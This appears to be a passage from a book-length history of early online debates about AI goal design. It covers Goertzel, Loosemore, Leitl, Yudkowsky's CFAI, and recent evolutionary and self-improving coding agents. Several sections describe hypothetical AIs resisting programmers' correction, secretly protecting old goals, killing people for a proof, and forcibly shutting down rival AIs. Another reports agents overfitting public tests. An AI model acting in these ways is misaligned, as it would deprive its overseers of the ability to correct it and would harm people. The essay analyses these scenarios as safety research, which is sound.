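Goertzel did describe a mechanism for kindness, in the message of 1 October 2000 that Atkins forwarded to the Extropians. He argued that selection would favor Internet AIs that were useful to people, and that they would not grow up among predators and prey, so he saw no reason for them to have an urge to attack. He didn't know what psychology would emerge once they were no longer mainly servants. He then pasted in several pages from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, about a future society of Webminds.

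A programmer gives a Webmind compassion by making its happiness rise when it senses that those it deals with are happy. Goertzel expected that programs that only wanted to please each other would become "a community of morons", babbling in mutual support. He therefore combined compassion with other sources of happiness, such as finding patterns and satisfying users, and had the Webminds pay each other for intelligent answers. Compassion would then make the community cleverer, because each member would want to give the others its best answers and share resources. He had not yet built a large network, but he reported that simulations supported the idea.

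He then acknowledged that although a community of selfish Webminds does worse than a compassionate one, a single selfish newcomer in a compassionate community does best of all and can "make itself king". Other owners see this and release selfish Webminds of their own, and "the compassionate society will dissolve". Altruists died out for the same reason in the group-selection simulation that Yudkowsky later described.

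Goertzel considered a global authority that would let only compassionate Webminds onto the Internet, but rejected it because nobody owned the Internet. The remaining option was ostracism, in which compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when a deal was profitable, so that selfishness was no longer an advantage. They would have to learn to recognize selfishness from outward signs, but selfish Webminds could learn to hide those signs. Some compassionate Webminds would also show them by accident and become outcasts, a result Goertzel compared to his own miserable years in middle school and high school.

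Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish Webmind earns 20% more per deal than a compassionate one, and that others refuse to deal with it whenever they detect its selfishness. If they never wrongly refuse a compassionate Webmind, selfishness earns less than compassion once they detect it more than one time in six. If they wrongly refuse 10% of deals with compassionate Webminds, they have to detect selfishness more than a quarter of the time. If selfishness doubles the profit per deal, they have to detect it more than half the time, even with no wrongful refusals. Ostracism can therefore work with imperfect detection, but it fails if detection doesn't keep up with selfish Webminds' improvements in hiding.

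Goertzel thought that smarter minds would be better both at spotting selfishness and at faking kindness, and that the two effects would "probably balance out". He placed his hope instead in the Webminds' ability to adapt. Humans are stuck with instincts that suited tribal life, whereas Webminds that found themselves too violent could rewire themselves, perhaps within a decade. But a Webmind that can remove its violence can also remove its compassion, and the selfish newcomer gives it a reason to do so. The argument therefore works only if the Webminds already want to be good when they start rewiring themselves.

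The passage meets Yudkowsky's demand for a concrete scenario, but it supports leaving goals to emergence much less than it seems to, because in Goertzel's scheme a programmer writes the compassion in. The benefit to the community emerges, followed by the pressure that destroys it. Goertzel mentioned one kindly motive that would arise without being designed, an urge to care for baby Webminds. It would spread because Webminds that looked after their young would have more successful young. That mechanism is real, but it doesn't produce kindness towards people.

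### Loosemore's objection from complex systems

Loosemore (2005) attacked the plan to design goals in advance. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a message to SL4 on 7 September 2005, he asked readers to consider systems made of many simple parts that adapt and exchange messages. Most behave chaotically, and some freeze soon after they start. A few settle into orderly patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the parts, and he reserved the word "emergent" for these.

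Loosemore's example was Conway's Game of Life, which uses a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules give rise to "gliders", small shapes that move diagonally across the grid, and "glider guns", which keep producing more gliders. People found these patterns by running the game. Loosemore was sure that nobody would ever find an equation that could derive a description of every such pattern from the rules.

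He thought that AI designers ignored this. They noticed that good reasoning follows certain principles, such as the Bayesian rules for revising beliefs given evidence, built those principles into the smallest parts of the machine, and assumed that the whole machine would reason the same way. He predicted that such a system might run well for a while on knowledge its programmers had prepared, then gradually stop working when it had to form its own concepts. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well in any small patch but not over a larger area.

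His "vital corollary" for Friendliness was that if every AGI that works is a complex system, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be Friendly. He left room for "other indications of Friendliness" short of a guarantee. In October he compared this to people's confidence that no tree will ever naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf, which nobody can prove. He thought asking for a proof about an AGI's behavior was as misguided as asking for one about the trees.

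When Loosemore (2006) reprinted the argument in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he added a cautious postscript saying that he had "overwhelming indications" that a Bayesian AGI would be complex, but that it might turn out not to be. In 2007 he published a version for researchers, "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", in a workshop volume that Goertzel co-edited. He recommended that AI researchers stop trying to deduce how a mind will behave from its parts, and instead build many variants and find out by experiment.

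The Game of Life supports a weaker conclusion than the one Loosemore drew from it. It may well be impossible to derive every pattern from the rules, but anyone can prove particular facts about the game. A square of four live cells stays the same forever if nothing touches it, and no disturbance can spread faster than one cell per step. An engineer who needs one guarantee can choose a design for which it is provable, and accept being unable to predict the rest of the system's behavior. Loosemore's best reply is that a mind has to learn. He wrote the next day that most of the complexity would come from the machinery that connects an AI's symbols to the world. A goal such as protecting people depends on that machinery, because the AI has to learn what counts as a person and as protection.

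### Many weak constraints instead of a goal stack

Loosemore criticized what he called a goal stack, a list of explicitly stated goals that an AI divides into smaller and smaller tasks. He later argued that this works for "put the red pyramid on the green block" but fails for "improve yourself", because the AI must first interpret that sentence and could do so in many ways.

Loosemore wanted a separate motivational system beneath the intellect to determine what the AI found pleasant or felt compelled to do. *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore, 2011) describes it as a diffuse collection of small agents that push the thinking part of the mind to want certain things and to pursue them only in ways that fit the system's constraints. No single statement defines the AI's purpose, and its character comes from the agents' combined pressures.

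This design is attractive because no single fault should change the AI's character. Suppose that 101 constraints vote on whether an action is acceptable, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that most of them are wrong is far below one in a billion. But if they were all learned from the same misleading examples, they could all be wrong at once, however many there are. Redundancy that helps against random damage therefore does little against a mistake in the original design, the kind Yudkowsky feared most.

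In August 2005 Loosemore had gone further and argued that an AI of this kind would tend towards compassion without anyone building it in. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) imagines a new AI whose only motive is curiosity. It reads about motivational systems, looks at its own blueprint and realizes that it could make itself enjoy anything. It then sees that some motives, including indifference, might eventually lead it to wipe out all sentient beings, which are rare and fragile, while compassion would prevent that. With "no criteria either way", Loosemore thought, the AI would lean slightly towards compassion, partly because it owes its existence to sentient beings. It would then shut down rival AIs until it had made them compassionate too.

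Atkins had already objected to this line of thought. He asked where in its software an AI that wants only to make paperclips would decide to override that goal, even though it may understand its own goal system perfectly. "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants," he wrote. Loosemore answered that he himself sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and would gladly switch off his anger for good. He said this wish came from self-knowledge and not from any further motive.

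Atkins has the stronger argument. A father who regrets shouting at his son loves him, and without that love, understanding his temper would give him no reason to change it. Likewise, the curious AI would prefer motives that keep sentient beings alive only if it already wanted them to survive, and Loosemore had stipulated that it had no feelings on the matter. He did give a step-by-step account, which is more than most believers in emergent kindness offered, but its decisive step assumes the kindness it is meant to explain. He also presented the result as only a slight inclination. He was far more confident later. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he dismisses as logically incoherent the whole class of scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly does terrible harm.

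### The answers Loosemore received

Yudkowsky asked for one technical result from complexity theory that would help someone make better-than-random guesses about something observable. Phil Goetz, another list member, had already invented a few examples. One was that an AI's goals, plotted by importance, would follow a mathematically regular pattern, with a few very important goals and a long tail of minor ones. Yudkowsky said that Goetz was making things up at random but that this was the sort of thing he wanted. Loosemore declined to give one, replying that he was questioning the whole approach and that no single equation could settle that. He compared Yudkowsky to the astronomers who explained every movement of the planets by adding another circle to their model.

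Yudkowsky's challenge was fair as a question about where to spend his time, and he conceded that he might one day study the subject and regret not having done so earlier. But the challenge doesn't answer the warning, because a theory that is useless for predicting what a system will do can still be right that nobody can predict it.

Michael Wilson, who was working on AI designs that could be proved Friendly and who spoke mainly for himself, gave the fullest answer. In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) argued that the Institute needed to know only that the outcomes an AI was working towards would stay within certain bounds, and didn't need to foresee its behavior or thoughts. He was happy for "all kinds of emergence" to occur inside those bounds. He pointed out that plenty of existing technology is already complex in some respects and predictable in others.

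This reply addresses the strongest version of Loosemore's claim, but Wilson acknowledged that nobody knew whether such an AI could run on a real computer. He thought one was probably possible in theory, given unlimited computing power, and as far as he knew, he was the only person working on the practical question. If none could run on a real computer, he agreed that builders would have to fall back on the best probabilistic methods they had, perhaps after first finding ways to make humans more intelligent. The dispute was therefore about a design that did not yet exist. Loosemore expected the need to learn to undermine it, while Wilson thought it was too important to dismiss before anyone had tried hard to develop it.

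Wilson thought that emergence might well produce intelligence, given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, and said that the Institute's staff would sleep better if this were false. But he expected the resulting AI to be hostile to human goals and morals.

Wilson took the same view of Loosemore's experiments. In October 2005 Loosemore proposed building small minds with different motivational systems, letting them interact in simple virtual worlds, and watching how they cooperated and responded to threats. Wilson found this "not unreasonable" in itself and noted that Goertzel had long favored something similar. But he called it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic", and said that finding a Friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. His fear makes sense for experiments with minds that can improve themselves, but much less for the small-scale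 systems Loosemore had described. The likelier problem with those is that results from a simple world would not hold for a superintelligence.

### One notion or two

People in this debate used "emergence" in at least two senses. In CFAI, Yudkowsky mostly used it to mean goals that nobody had designed. Goertzel and Loosemore mostly meant behavior of a whole system that people can't easily work out from its parts. The Lifeboat Foundation summarizes Goertzel's definition as patterns that appear when things come together and that none of them has alone. In the 2005 SL4 debate, Goertzel also defined unpredictable emergence as behavior that someone could work out from the parts in principle, but only with far too much computation to be practical.

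Philosophers distinguish what is hard to deduce from what is impossible to deduce. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles, and strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced from them even in principle. Goertzel's definition describes weak emergence. Loosemore sometimes wrote as though he meant the strong kind, but his own example is weak, because anyone who runs the Game of Life will see the gliders appear. He claimed that people can find out what such a system does only by running it. Yudkowsky thought nobody could safely run that experiment with a seed AI.

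Some of the quarrel was therefore a misunderstanding. Goertzel could expect a mind's abilities to emerge from its modules and still write its compassion by hand, and Yudkowsky's blank-check complaint doesn't apply to that plan. But Loosemore's argument connects the two notions. If nobody can work out a mind's overall behavior from the rules its designers wrote, some of that behavior will be undesigned, however carefully they wrote the rules. This counts against the claims that people can build a Friendly goal system into a mind and verify it. It doesn't support leaving the goals to emerge either, because a person who can't predict what will emerge has no grounds for expecting it to be good.

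## Whether a mind could be designed without evolution

Loosemore doubted that anyone could work out a mind's behavior from its design. Leitl (2000) had already asked whether anyone could design a mind at all, though he agreed with the Institute that evolved AI was extremely unlikely to be friendly. If nobody could design one, the only workable method would be evolution, which the Institute had argued was unsafe.

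### Leitl's challenge

On 6 September 2000, Leitl ruled out explicit programming and joked about ordering a computer to build a superintelligence, only to get the standard error message for something it has no instructions to make. His evidence was that the software industry was not improving at anything like an exponential rate. In May he had also pointed to circuits evolved on reconfigurable chips. They did limited jobs far more compactly than human designs, though he admitted that the method did not yet scale to complex tasks.

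On 18 September, Leitl (2000) asked Yudkowsky in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* how a team of human programmers was supposed to get through the complexity barrier without evolutionary algorithms, and wanted either evidence or a theoretical argument. Six days later he asked for an architecture outline, specifications and source code instead of more posts, writing that "nothing convinces like a killer demo."

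Yudkowsky replied to the first message within hours, writing that evolution is what remains of intelligent design when the intelligence is zero. He asked why a seed AI, if he had one, should test millions of unintelligent mutations when it could test millions of intelligent ones.

Matt Gingell, another member of the list, pointed out that this assumes somebody already has an intelligent machine. Evolution doesn't require one, which is why he found it interesting as a way to start. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence isn't all or nothing, and that a builder should use whatever amount is available, "even if it's just a little tiny bit". A program that alters meaningful features of a design already does better than one that scrambles the raw data.

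That is a good reason to prefer slightly intelligent changes to blind ones, but it doesn't show that a slightly intelligent program can improve itself until it reaches general intelligence. Hall (2007) notes in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

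Leitl's preferred method had no better record. Hal Finney, who also posted to the list, went through the assumptions behind Leitl's fear of a runaway evolved AI, starting with the assumption that evolution would produce any AI at all. Yudkowsky doubted this too. He had written in a 1998 message that computers powerful enough to run a thousand evolving seed AIs were unlikely to arrive before computers powerful enough to run one that improved itself.

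### Waiting for uploads

Leitl wanted to pause evolved AI only until uploads were mature, and he did not think that giving up a technology worked for long. He proposed to slow down evolved AI, speed up uploading, move as many people as possible into that faster form of life, and only then end the pause. He said only that this "might" save everyone.

Atkins thought the plan unrealistic. He didn't expect a "Turing Police", a force to track down and contain other people's AIs, to exist within the next 20 years, the most time he allowed. Leitl replied that perhaps there should be one, but said he was no good at politics and didn't expect the threat to become relevant for two to three decades. He also said the logic of the debate had driven him to a position he formerly "wouldn't dream to hold".

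When Atkins said in the same exchange that there were no plans to use evolutionary programming, he probably meant breeding whole minds. Yudkowsky's 1998 design had included small evolving processes inside the AI, for jobs such as forming intuitions, but he had never proposed mutating the AI as a whole. Atkins's reply was a fair answer about danger, but Leitl had also asked whether the Institute's method could work, and the absence of Turing Police has no bearing on that.

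On 6 October Leitl described his own approach. He would use neuroscience to narrow the search, then evolve large networks of simple units, each of which changes state in response to the units connected to it. The rules for wiring the network would also evolve, as would the mutation procedure, because it "needs to learn what parts of the genome need to be modified". Leitl therefore did not want mutation to stay blind either, and he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over where the first intelligence would come from.

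### Thinking more and mutating less

CFAI expands Yudkowsky's short reply into an argument about how to use computing power. Yudkowsky conceded that a billion blind mutations can often beat a few dozen attempts by human designers, and that people might miss some good designs because they tend to build in separate modules. But he thought nobody had ever made a fair comparison, since no human team has the patience for a billion attempts. He argued that a seed AI would be fast enough to try, using what he called "atomically intelligent mutations", changes that a mind has thought about one by one.

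In his example, an AI has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 of them to test any change to itself. It can use the full budget to try one change with 990 units of thought, ten changes with 90 units each, 50 with 10 units each, or 100 blind changes with none.

Yudkowsky asked which option was most likely to succeed but gave no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. If each of n attempts independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten attempts at 5% each, that chance is about 40%, so the AI should prefer the single attempt only if 990 units of thought give it more than a 40% chance of working. If each of the ten attempts has a 1% chance, the single attempt needs only more than about a 10% chance.

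Suppose that the single attempt has a 50% chance. The other options match it under these conditions:

| Thought per attempt | Number of attempts | Chance each attempt needs |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.7% |

Blind mutation is therefore competitive if about one random change in 145 is an improvement. That might be true of a few numerical settings, but it is very unlikely for the planning machinery of a mind, where nearly every random change does nothing or breaks something.

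The answer also depends on how many resources each test uses. If testing a change took 0.01 units, the same resources would allow 100,000 blind attempts, and each would need only about a 1-in-144,000 chance of working. Yudkowsky therefore thought near-blind mutation made sense for something as small as a sorting routine. Testing a whole AI on a full set of practical problems uses so many resources that the AI might as well think hard about each change first.

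Human teams are a poor guide here, because a thousand people can't merge into one large brain, whereas an AI can pool its computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a hundred chips that is then given a thousand faster ones. He expected it to do best by using all of them to think about how to improve itself. An advocate of evolution would instead have it run a hundred copies of itself on ten chips each, make them compete, and breed from the winners.

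The arithmetic doesn't show which of them is right. When the chances are small, ten attempts are almost ten times as likely to produce a success as one, so the single attempt is better only if eleven times the thought makes it roughly ten times as likely to succeed as each of the ten. The formula also holds only if attempts fail independently. Ten ideas from the same mind may share a mistake, in which case a few random changes are more useful than the formula implies.

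The argument also doesn't answer Gingell's objection, because it starts with an AI that can already think usefully about its own design. CFAI calls directed evolution a tool of "infant AIs", which are too limited to get anything done without many near-blind attempts. If infant AIs need evolution and humans can't design anything better than an infant, Leitl's worry still applies, so Yudkowsky had to show that humans could design something better.

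### *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper for a book that Goertzel was co-editing, argued that human designers have an advantage over evolution because they can plan ahead. Its example was an eye that needs a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve. If the genes for each part occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one animal in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution therefore has to build such systems gradually, out of parts that were already useful for something else, while a designer can add all five parts at once.

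He concluded that an AI need not repeat the history of the human brain, in which a great deal of specialized machinery accumulated before general intelligence appeared. Programmers could start with primitive versions of all the right parts, working together as a "complete but imbecilic mind". The mind could then help to build the rest. The paper divides it into five levels:

1. **Code**, the program at the bottom.
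2. **Sensory modalities**, the counterparts of systems such as human vision.
3. **Concepts**, which the mind abstracts from its experience.
4. **Thoughts**, which combine concepts.
5. **Deliberation**, the sequences of thoughts that solve problems.

Yudkowsky spent much of the paper attacking the hope that one simple principle will produce intelligence. He called this hope "physics envy" and blamed it for the field's failures. He said neural networks and evolutionary computation were among the tools that had become popular because they work on their own. He described them as "generically" intelligent, meaning that people can train them on any problem that is easy enough for the available computing power, but he did not consider them generally intelligent.

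The paper supplied one of the things Leitl had requested, an architecture outline. It had no source code or demonstration, and the Institute never built the design.

### Minds that people trained

The leading AI models of 2026 come from one of the tools that Yudkowsky thought insufficient. Engineers design a large neural network, choose its training data and a way to score its output, and fill the network with random numbers. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts these numbers. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and the computer measures the error. The computer calculates whether raising or lowering each number would have reduced the error, and adjusts them all slightly accordingly. It repeats this process an enormous number of times.

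Training a neural network is neither blind evolution nor explicit design, because a calculation determines the direction of every change but nobody decides what any particular number should do. Leitl was right that programmers would not write such a mind by hand, at least for the most capable systems so far, but wrong that breeding and copying the brain were the only other routes in sight. By copying he meant reproducing the brain's development, which neural networks don't do, although they borrow from biology. Yudkowsky was right that people could do without breeding. His view of neural networks has held up badly, although he did say that what they could do depended on computing power, and engineers now have vastly more of it. The networks may also contain many specialized parts that formed during training, so the outcome counts more heavily against his method than against his description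 of intelligence.

In May 2000 a contributor to the Extropians list argued for a general algorithm that would learn without feedback by looking for the most compact theory that covers its examples. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil rejected both programming intelligence "link by link" and leaving a huge genetic algorithm to produce it. He emphasized that the brain arises from a fairly simple initial program and that its connections then organize themselves through experience.

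This result is awkward for the Institute's case, because trained models are made without evolution, yet nobody writes their goals into them. The warning that a process improves only what its score measures still applies to trained models, but the warning about random damage to unscored traits mostly doesn't, because gradient descent doesn't scatter mutations through the network.

### AlphaEvolve and intelligent mutation

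Evolutionary search has returned in a form close to the one CFAI imagined, with trained models proposing the mutations. *Organon* (2026) traces the approach to ELM in 2022 and FunSearch in 2023. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A user supplies a starting program and a fitness metric, and the system runs the usual evolutionary loop, except that a language model writes each change after seeing earlier programs and their scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes as "not random character flips".

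AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on. Google has since used it to help design chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). By July 2026, Google was selling it to all its cloud customers (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026).

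Later results support CFAI's claim that intelligent mutations need fewer attempts. FunSearch used small models and millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, so the reduction can't all be credited to the stronger models. But because AlphaEvolve needs so few attempts, its users can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one, and Yudkowsky expected thought to be worthwhile in that situation.

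Georgiev and colleagues tested something close to his budget problem. On a fairly easy problem about an inequality, they compared a strong language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so using it over many runs was the cheapest way to beat the published record. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in weak ones, perhaps because the weak models added variety. More thought per attempt is therefore better for hard problems but can waste money on easy ones.

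Selection may matter less in evolutionary search than the name suggests. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, and two simpler methods $20 each for nine mathematical problems. The simplest method asked a model for many programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run successfully regardless of score, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. When the researchers restated one problem in a better form, all three methods improved by much more than any had gained by searching. Most of the useful intelligence seems to have come from the model and from the people who framed the problem.

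The mutations are also less intelligent than CFAI's phrase implies. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. In a typical run, the winning program was only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the budget went to branches that led nowhere. On programming contests, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, doing well on the public tests but not on hidden ones. Selection can still reward fitting the test even when the mutations come from an intelligent source.

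Yudkowsky also predicted that a maturing AI would give up directed evolution for "anything bigger than a quicksort, if that". AlphaEvolve evolves programs hundreds of lines long, so the method has lasted longer than he expected. But its model only proposes changes within a loop that humans designed, and according to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve does not retrain the model on the problem. Researchers have begun to let AI control the loop as well. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent runs the whole search and a separate program scores its results.

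Some agents now improve themselves without scoring each new version. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) lets agents rewrite their own instructions and tools using records of earlier attempts. Average success rose in all six settings tested, at a lower cost than searches that tested every candidate. The underlying language model stayed the same, so these agents are still well short of a seed AI.

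*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) compares an agent that improved itself without running tests with agents produced by two evolutionary methods. The first agent's score on a coding benchmark rose from 60.0% to 85.6% in about five hours. The evolutionary methods, which each ran at least 800 tests, reached 86.7% in 43 hours and 88.3% in 16 hours. On other benchmarks, the first agent still outperformed its starting version, while the agents evolved on the first benchmark improved little or got worse.

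## What it meant to design a goal explicitly

Yudkowsky thought that people should design the goals of a seed AI on purpose, whereas nobody writes the goals of a trained language model. Much of his design is machinery for finding and correcting the mistakes he thought programmers were nearly certain to make. He wrote in CFAI that Friendly AI does not consist of "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow."

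Yudkowsky also thought that people worried too much about wording. Much of the debate consisted of carefully phrased wishes and clever ways for a machine to misread them. A person who decides to cross the street doesn't pave it over or spend the rest of their life crossing it. The words "cross the street" rule out neither, but the person already knows what the crossing is for. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI that background, because no wording could replace it.

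### Content, acquisition and structure

CFAI splits the work into three problems. Content is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is making it able to learn what Friendliness is, and structure is making it want to learn. Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but anyone building a dangerously intelligent AI would first have to solve the general problem of learning anyway. Structure was the special burden on people who cared about safety, since an AI could learn everything about human morality and have no wish to act on it.

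He provisionally defined the goal's content by what people want for themselves. The AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people don't consent to, should try to address these when it sees them, and should try to fulfill people's requests. He considered this definition a very small part of the design. He thought that with a good enough structure, someone with no theory of ethics might succeed just by answering the AI's questions on instinct, though he stressed the "might".

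### One goal at the top

In this design, Friendliness is the only thing the AI values for its own sake. Everything else, including subgoals, has value only to the extent that the AI predicts it will serve Friendliness. In CFAI's diagram of a simple choice, doing action A is worth 14.81 more than not doing it, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to A has a value of 12.29. If one of A's benefits shrinks and A's advantage falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35 without anyone adjusting it. With enough computing power, the AI could do without subgoals and judge every action directly by its effect on Friendliness.

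In Yudkowsky's design, self-improvement has value to the AI only if it serves Friendliness. If the AI instead had a separate drive to improve itself, it would sometimes have to overrule that drive, even if Friendliness were its strongest drive.

Yudkowsky applied the same rule to the programmers, who might want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself and little of it helping the people in the room. He told them to ask themselves why they wanted this and to give the AI their reasoning, which was presumably that a more capable Friendly AI would help more people later. They might be tempted to make self-improvement a second supergoal with a large weight instead, but he saw no valid reason ever to turn a programmer's subgoal into an AI's supergoal.

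The Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe, in which an AI kills everyone for the sake of a proof, shows why he was so strict. The proof is a subgoal for the people who ask for it, but an AI that has it as a supergoal lacks their reasons for wanting it. Teaching the AI more about people doesn't fix this. It might learn only that they are likely to interfere, because new knowledge changes its views on how to reach a supergoal without changing the supergoal itself.

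Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake because they trust absolute commands. Humans who allow themselves exceptions to a principle tend to find them where it suits them, so other humans learn to prefer principles without exceptions. He expected an AI to have no such bias unless someone built it in, so an absolute command would lose the context without benefiting the AI's makers.

The argument also reveals a problem with his own design. If the programmers misdescribe Friendliness, their mistake is at the top of the goal system too, and ordinary learning won't remove it.

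### Two puzzles

Yudkowsky had seen this trouble before he wrote CFAI. On 28 September 2000, he posted two puzzles about a seed AI with Friendliness as its supergoal in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He asked for answers that were basic features of the AI's architecture or of the programming method, rather than "ad-hoc patches", because nobody could think of a patch for everything in advance.

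Yudkowsky asked whether later, superintelligent versions of an AI might favor its complex subgoals over Friendliness, the goal they serve. The best way to play chess is the same whether the player's final aim is Friendliness or hostility, so an AI that works mostly on chess, programming and planning will learn a great deal about those subgoals and hardly anything about Friendliness. Friendliness, and the reasoning that connects it to everything else, would stay "crystalline and brittle".

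The other puzzle was how to get an AI to accept correction. An early version will have a simplified or mistaken goal that its programmers will want to change, but the change would interfere with the AI's current goal. He also asked how anyone could detect an AI that had realized it must protect its old goals in secret.

Dan Fabulich answered the same day in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* (Fabulich, 2000). He called the takeover by subgoals "a feature, not a bug", because he wanted the AI to work out the meaning of life and to overwrite Friendliness if it found something better. Yudkowsky had held a similar view two years earlier. For the correction puzzle, Fabulich suggested either shutting a primitive AI down and restarting it with new goals, or giving it from the start the goal of doing what its makers ask, even if they change their minds. A restart works while the AI is too simple to prevent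 it. CFAI later used an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI to show a flaw in the goal of obeying.

### Statements as evidence

CFAI's answer to the correction puzzle starts with the AI treating a programmer's keystrokes as evidence, rather than copying the programmer's statement into its goals. The AI estimates how likely those keystrokes would be if the statement were true and if it were false, as a doctor would with a test result.

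In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It expects its programmers to say so most of the time if they agree, to object most of the time if they don't, and very rarely to say the opposite of the truth. He counted the cases in 100,000 imaginary worlds:

| What the programmer says | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is unFriendly | Chance that it is Friendly |
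|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "It is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection from a programmer lowers the AI's confidence that an action is Friendly from 90% to almost zero, because the AI assigns a very low probability to programmers condemning a Friendly action by mistake.

The method makes honesty a technical requirement. If programmers label their statements 99% certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. The programmers cannot make the AI trust them by telling it to, since untrustworthy people would say the same. If the AI concludes from other evidence that there is a 0.2% chance its programmers overstate everything, their assurances cannot raise its confidence above 99.8%. Ordinary mistakes lower its confidence only somewhat, but a deliberate lie about the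 basis of its goals could discredit nearly everything they had told it.

### External reference semantics

Yudkowsky wanted an AI's evidence about its goal to be evidence about Friendliness itself. An AI has external reference semantics if it regards its stored goal as a fallible description of a goal that exists apart from the description. Similarly, people understand that their belief that the sky is blue could be wrong, and that changing the belief wouldn't change the sky.

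An AI that regards its supergoals as correct by definition has reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three supergoals and the programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees. It judges both futures by its current goals, which include the one the programmers want to delete, so it refuses.

CFAI compares three ways in which an AI might think of its aim:

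- **Whatever is stored under the name "Friendliness".** The AI could replace the stored content with something easier and count that as success.
- **Exactly what the description lists.** The AI won't cheat by editing the list, but it will also resist programmers who want to improve it.
- **The thing that the description approximates.** The AI has no reason to cheat, and it has a reason to welcome better information.

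If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect a decision, because it applies equally to every option, but it matters when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50% chance if it doesn't, whichever answer is true. It can therefore calculate that asking is worthwhile without knowing what it will learn.

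Yudkowsky warned against simply attaching an adjustable number to each goal and letting certain signals raise or lower it. He argued that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," and that the signals would probably become the AI's goal.

Under external reference, the AI has a reason to ask its programmers only while it believes they know something about Friendliness that it doesn't. If it became confident in a wrong description and stopped regarding them as good evidence, it would lose interest in being corrected. External reference also doesn't settle where the programmers' knowledge comes from or what the AI should do when they are all wrong.

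### Shapers and anchors

Shaper/anchor semantics deal with where that knowledge comes from. A shaper is anything that helps produce a moral conclusion, such as a principle, a factual belief or a habit of reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the shapers along with the conclusions, so that it could predict its programmers' answers to new questions and notice when an answer rested on a mistake.

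His example was a proposal that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as other people's. Most people would reject it at once because they can see no reason for the exception. If the proposer says that he would be miserable in a world where these people were equals, his critics will appeal to the principle that everyone counts the same. If he says that such people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get, he has made a factual claim that anyone can check. An AI that knew only the verdict would have learned one fact about surnames, but one that knew the shapers behind it could also reject a similar proposal about birthdays.

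Elsewhere in CFAI, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. Suppose a programmer from the left-hand faction tells a traffic AI that people should drive on the left. The AI traces his statement to a wish to save lives and a belief that the left is safer. If the accident figures show that the right is safer, the AI keeps the wish, drops the belief and sends the cars to the right, which goes against his instruction but serves his wish to save lives.

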